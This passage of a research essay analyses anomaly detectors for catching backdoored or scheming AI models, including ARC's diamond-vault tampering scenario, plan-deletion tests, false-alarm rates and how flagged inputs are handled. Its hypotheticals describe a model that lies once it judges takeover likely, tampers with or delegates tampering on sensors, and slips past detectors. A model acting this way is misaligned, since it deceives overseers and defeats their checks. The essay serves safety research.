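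Dormant mechanisms are still hard to detect, even though the parts must add up to the full weights and so can't leave out a backdoor. If the data used for the decomposition contain no checkerboards, the second number that the wing unit receives is always zero. A single part (1, 1) then fits the data exactly as well as the two parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training doesn't favor either option. If the decomposition uses the single part, the frog and the airplane both need it, and the detector doesn't flag the frog.

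Combining this approach with the search for a failing explanation might help. Both decompositions fit the trusted airplanes, but the one that splits the weights lets the search keep only (1, 0), which works on every trusted airplane and fails on the frog. Nobody would need to know in advance that the checkerboard mattered. But the detector would also flag a harmless picture that activated the wing units in a way no trusted airplane had.

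### Doing without an explanation

The influence detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoids the question of completeness by measuring only whether small weight changes affect the losses on two inputs in the same way. It does not identify which parts of the network make up the normal mechanism.

This would probably pick up some of the difference the circuit misses for the last frog. Suppose the loss on an airplane depends equally on the weight from long edges to the wing unit and the weight from the wing unit to "airplane". The loss on the frog depends equally on the weight from the checkerboard to the wing unit and the same final weight. If the three weights are independent and have equal variance, the two losses have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1 for two airplanes. If the checkerboard weight has five times the variance of the others, because trusted inputs don't constrain it,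 the correlation falls to 0.29.

The influence signal weakens gradually as the trigger reuses more of the normal mechanism, whereas the circuit score either catches the trigger or misses it entirely. If each loss depended equally on ten weights with equal variances, and the losses shared nine of those weights, their correlation would be 0.9, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation among airplanes.

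A reviewer also can't tell from a correlation what was unusual about an input. Jenner and his collaborators note that many detectors can identify the part of the activations that made an input stand out, such as an unusually large value in one direction. They suggest using interpretability on these parts after an input is flagged, to help decide whether the anomaly is bad.

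## Harmless novelty, rare anomalies and false alarms

The share of a detector's flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare real anomalies are. Suppose a model handles a million inputs, 10 of which are anomalous, and a detector catches all 10 while flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours to get through them all.

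This detector has an AUROC of at least 0.99, because every anomaly scores higher than 99% of normal inputs. The AUROC would be the same if anomalies made up half of the inputs instead of one in 100,000, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise a very large number of false alarms for each anomaly it catches. The table applies the bell-curve model from the previous section to the same million inputs and shows how many of the 10 anomalies a detector would catch on average.

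| AUROC | With 10,000 false alarms | With 1,000 false alarms | With 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

Johnston and colleagues' main detectors had average scores between 0.73 and 0.94 on quirky models. A detector with such a score would miss nearly every anomaly if it were limited to 10 false alarms. Even the influence detector's 0.982 on the inferred-job backdoor is below the score in the third row.

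The last column is probably optimistic, because real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Ordinary tests are also too small to check its figures. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 normal inputs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or 3,000 false alarms per million normal inputs. An AUROC of 1.000 on a test of that size doesn't rule this out.

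Researchers have mostly set thresholds at a percentile of the trusted scores, at the point that catches 95% of known anomalies, or wherever labelled attacks give the best result. A defender might do better to base the threshold on how many flags reviewers can check. If they can check 100 per million inputs, the threshold must be at about the 99.99th percentile of normal scores. A defender who uses the highest trusted score as the threshold needs about 30,000 trusted inputs to be 95% confident that it reaches this percentile, compared with 299 for the 99th percentile. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about a third of the anomalies at the 99.99th percentile.

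A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it also has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, counting only inputs that both flag reduces the 10,000 false alarms to 100. If it shares a fifth of the first detector's false alarms, 2,000 remain. Independence is hard to achieve, since the activation detectors in EleutherAI's tests mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

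### Rare cases from a familiar source

Mark Xu gave a more hopeful estimate in his interview with Filan. He assumed that new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. If a mechanism never operates on a million trusted inputs, it probably operates on no more than about one input in a million. A detector that flags every input that uses a mechanism missing from the trusted set should have a false positive rate of roughly one in a million, and more trusted data would lower it.

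This reasoning covers only one harmless mechanism, and a model may have many. A mechanism that operates on a share p of inputs is missing from n trusted inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it causes false alarms at an average rate of p(1 − p)ⁿ. This rate peaks at about 0.37/n, when p is about 1/n. With a million trusted inputs and 10,000 harmless mechanisms of this rarity, the rates add up to 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms per million inputs. Xu's estimate is therefore right only if the model has few rare mechanisms, or if the detector groups mechanisms so coarsely that many rare cases count as one.

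Xu hopes for coarse mechanisms of this kind. A model that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it saw in training, so a detector shouldn't flag them. He makes a similar point about an AI journalist reporting on an unprecedented event, an attempted coup in Russia that its leader called off after a day. Nothing is anomalous if the AI describes what its cameras show and sends the story to the newspaper as usual, but the detector should flag it if it starts making things up.

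Filan wasn't convinced. He asked Xu to imagine that the AI belongs to the Russian military command and has to work out what to do about the coup, a problem it has never considered. One could describe its reasoning generally enough to count as usual, but at that level of generality, a model that always waits for a chance to take over is also doing the usual thing when the chance comes.

### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

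ARC's essay describes the same difficulty with the diamond in the vault. The diamond can appear safe on camera because:

- nobody tries to steal it
- somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them
- somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Christiano thought the method could probably distinguish the clever defence from tampering, but it may also distinguish the defence from cases where nobody attempts a theft. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, neither the defence nor the tampering is needed to explain why the diamond usually appears safe there. Any tolerance ε large enough to leave the tampering out of the explanation may also be large enough to leave out the defence, in which case both would get the lowest possible score and the detector would flag a creative solution by the AI as strongly as a theft.

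Harmless novelty matters because people often want AI systems to do things that nobody has done before. Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's essay, gave a safe cure for cancer as an example. There are no past successes to compare it with, so nobody can check that the drug works "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Xu similarly told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason. For example, the devil might challenge the AI to a game of chess for the diamond. If the AI won, it would have kept the diamond in a new way, but the cameras would still be working as usual.

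Christiano also thought the method would be useful without this distinction. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms might still find plans that no human could understand. If the worry is a deceptive model, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human oversight.

### Using two sensors

ARC's proposed remedy needs at least two sensors, such as a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate underneath it. With only a camera, Christiano saw no way to identify which point in the chain of causes behind the picture is "the diamond is safe". With two sensors, one can look for the earliest point where the causes of their readings meet. The causes meet at the diamond being safe if nobody tries to steal it or if a defence works, but not if a robber tampers with each sensor.

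In Xu's version, the diamond is present half of the time in the trusted set, so each sensor reads "diamond" half of the time. Independent sensors would both read "diamond" a quarter of the time, but these do so half of the time, because both respond to the diamond. The detector starts from this agreement:

1. Find an explanation of why both sensors so often look good together on the trusted set.
2. Keep the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of this agreement. Each of them has to include the link from "the diamond is safe" to both sensors looking good together, since nearly all the trusted cases depend on it.
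3. For a new input, drop every sub-explanation that can't account for the camera's reading on its own and the plate's reading on its own.
4. Among those left, find the one that explains least of the two sensors looking good together. Flag the input if it explains little.

Suppose a new defence has stopped a thief. A sub-explanation of the camera's reading alone has to include the step from the defence to the diamond being safe. Step 2 already requires the link from a safe diamond to both sensors looking good together. The sub-explanation therefore also explains the joint reading, so the detector doesn't flag the input.

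If a robber has tampered with both sensors, a sub-explanation can include the tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate but leave out the link that makes the two effects occur together. This link is barely needed to explain the trusted set, because if each sensor malfunctions independently one time in a thousand, both do so only one time in a million. The sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for both at once, so the detector flags the input.

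ARC's explanations can explain each of two sensor readings without explaining why they occur together, because they are estimates that use averages and covariances and don't have to include every logical consequence. For example, an explanation can include the tampering's effect on each sensor's average but leave out its effect on their covariance.

Xu illustrates what this would change with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. An AI that searches for the cheapest way to make both sensors read "diamond" will pull the last two levers for $2. If it also has to pass the test above, it will pull the first three and build the wall for $3.

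Filan objected that tampering can have a common cause too. A capable AI that wants the diamond to appear safe will make both sensors show that it is, so its wish explains both readings. Xu answered that wanting a result doesn't make a particular action achieve it, so the explanation also has to include how the action changed each sensor, and these effects are separate. He admitted that he found this area confusing, particularly how anyone would know that the trusted set was clean if the AI had always aimed only at making the diamond appear safe. One idea was to compare the AI with a randomly initialised one, which couldn't hack the sensors.

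Allowing the diamond to be in the vault for any reason also has a drawback. A fake with the right look and weight would affect both sensors through one cause, the object on the plate. If the model doesn't represent "a diamond is on the plate" separately from "something like a diamond is on the plate", the fake could go unflagged. A third sensor that fakes can't fool would help, and Christiano expected the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. But he couldn't tell whether the remedy would work until ARC had settled how explanations and attribution work, and ARC had mostly put the question aside until then.

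### Deleting parts of a plan

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can tell harmless novelty from tampering using examples alone. Suppose no trusted case involves nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could count this as the usual reason for the diamond being there while still counting tampering as anomalous.

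Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that events as strange as this would cause false alarms, but he expected false alarms far more often, even when a robber just used a somewhat different type of drill. He wasn't sure this was a meaningful disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about. In a comment on the first post, an ARC researcher named false positives as one of the biggest objections.

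By then, ARC had a different proposal for separating tampering from harmless novelty, based on the effects of incomplete tampering. It requires a model that predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a given plan. One deletes different selections of the plan's actions, gets a new prediction each time, and treats the plan as suspicious if the cameras disagree in any of these predictions. An honest plan with missing actions may fail, perhaps because the AI no longer locks the door, but then every camera shows an empty vault. If the plan is to feed false pictures to two cameras, deleting one of these actions leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none.

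Matolcsi likes the idea but has four objections.

Nobody knows how to delete part of the AI's plan. If the plan were in English, one could delete half of the sentences, but ARC assumes that the AI writes its plans in an internal code that people can't read. Matolcsi thinks crude deletions might still work, and he supports related research that adds noise to a model's activations to see whether this reveals deception. But he doesn't see how either approach relates to ARC's explanations.

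**There are too many selections.** A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. This worries him less, because an efficient search probably exists. In the simple case, where each of two actions tampers with one camera, deleting each action with probability one half removes exactly one of the two half of the time, so ten random attempts would all miss the disagreement in about one plan in a thousand.

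The AI could delegate the tampering by hiring people to tamper with the cameras or building another AI to do so. Its own plan may then consist of a single action, and deleting that action gives a consistent picture of an empty vault. One response would be to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the people it hired will tamper with the first camera", instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest plan also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the cameras disagree.

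Delegation also makes the explanation hard to write. People can explain why a shop has food on its shelves without knowing the details, by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. This kind of explanation can't distinguish honest protection from tampering, since "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both. Christiano replied in 2026 that if an AI builds another AI, nobody, including the AI that built it, can be sure the new one is aligned. ARC's plan is a way to align current kinds of systems and doesn't guarantee that every later system will be safe.

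Suppose a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all. If half of the AI's defensive actions are deleted, half of the cameras show false pictures and the rest don't, so the test flags a completely honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Of the four, I think delegation is the worst for safety because it lets real tampering through, whereas the robber's tampering causes only false alarms. Both cases are ordinary, since capable agents delegate work and thieves tamper with cameras.

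### Whether a betrayal is new at all

A scheming model raises the opposite worry, that the detector will find nothing new because, as Matolcsi argues, the model always acts for the same reason. Xu answered that one of the model's internal checks comes out differently. When Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning would be part of the normal explanation π, Christiano explained in the comments on ARC's essay how the algorithm would use this difference.

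Suppose that a model estimates its chance of a successful takeover on every input and lies if the chance exceeds 50%. On the trusted set, the estimate never exceeds 5%, so the model always tells the truth. A sub-explanation that replaces the decision with the constant "tell the truth" therefore still explains everything the model does on that set. On a later input, the estimate is 60% and the model lies. The sub-explanation predicts a truthful answer, so it fails to explain the lie and the algorithm flags the input. The model's goal and its method of deciding are the same as before, but it has acted on a new belief about its chances, so the decision step needs a different explanation.

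This seems a good answer to the simple form of the argument, but it is weaker if the model has already committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion, as Matolcsi suspects it might have. If the model decided to deceive people on 200 of a million trusted inputs, the constant fails on those 200, and the algorithm can use the constant only if the tolerance ε is at least 0.02%. A larger ε also lets the algorithm leave out more harmless mechanisms, which causes more false alarms.

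Even with a clean trusted set, the same step produces false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, the algorithm can also replace the answer to "is there a robber?" with a constant "no". It would then flag any response the AI made to the first robber.

### What to do with a flag

ARC's essay suggests shutting the model down when it betrays its developers and retraining it on the input in question. For less serious cases, Xu describes a routine in which people inspect each flagged input and, if its mechanism is harmless, add it to a list of approved ones. If there were 10,000 rare mechanisms to approve, reviewers would approve each one only once, so false alarms would become less common over time. The routine suits a world that changes slowly enough for people to keep up with reviewing new mechanisms.

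New sensors also have to be added gradually. If developers add a sixth camera to a vault with five, the detector's definition of a safe diamond won't cover it until they collect a new trusted set, using the first five cameras to confirm that the diamond is there. If they replaced all the cameras at once, they would have nothing to check the new ones against.

Inspection helps only if people can tell a harmless case from a bad one. Xu imagines an AI that has killed everyone except one person, who is locked in a box with access to every sensor ever built. The AI has hacked the sensors, so the survivor can't tell that anyone is dead. Similarly, a reviewer shouldn't approve a flagged plan just because the predicted camera pictures look fine, since the plan was flagged because those pictures might be misleading. Approving a bad plan also adds its mechanism to the approved list, so the detector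 will let it through next time.

Retraining a model on the cases a detector flags may teach the model to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding the behaviour. In *returning to arc*, Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty.

With a thousand false alarms for each real anomaly, blocking every flagged output before anyone has inspected it is worthwhile only if letting an anomaly through does at least a thousand times as much harm as blocking a normal output. This could easily be true of an AI with access to a bank's payment system, where a wrongly blocked transfer can wait an hour, but it is unlikely to be true of a system that sorts film reviews. An intermediate option is to answer flagged inputs with a weaker but trusted model, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't leave the user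 without one.

However, waiting can be more dangerous than acting. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and the AI has to do something drastic and new to deflect it. The detector should flag the plan because it is anomalous, but blocking it would kill everyone. The detector would also flag an AI that used the meteor as a distraction to start a rebellion. ARC acknowledges in its essay that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that people may be unable to supervise the flagged cases properly. Developers would then need some other safeguard.

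Flags are most useful where discarding a good input does little harm. Johnston and colleagues mention investigating or discarding suspicious training signals. If a developer discards 1% of its training data, it loses only about 1% of its useful data even if 99.9% of what it discards is harmless, and nobody has to review the flags. The main danger is that the discarded data may be concentrated in rare subjects, which the model would then learn poorly. False alarms are also fairly manageable when auditing a day's records afterward, because reviewers can group similar flags and start with the largest or strangest groups, though any harm may already have occurred.

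Christiano's comments on *returning to arc* suggest a way to sort flags by their likely consequences. If ARC's methods worked, developers could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over and stay low when the model defends the diamond in a new but honest way. But it would miss a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated, and no one can yet compute such an estimate for a real model. Without it, developers may have AI assistants that warn of danger but no way to tell whether the danger is real.
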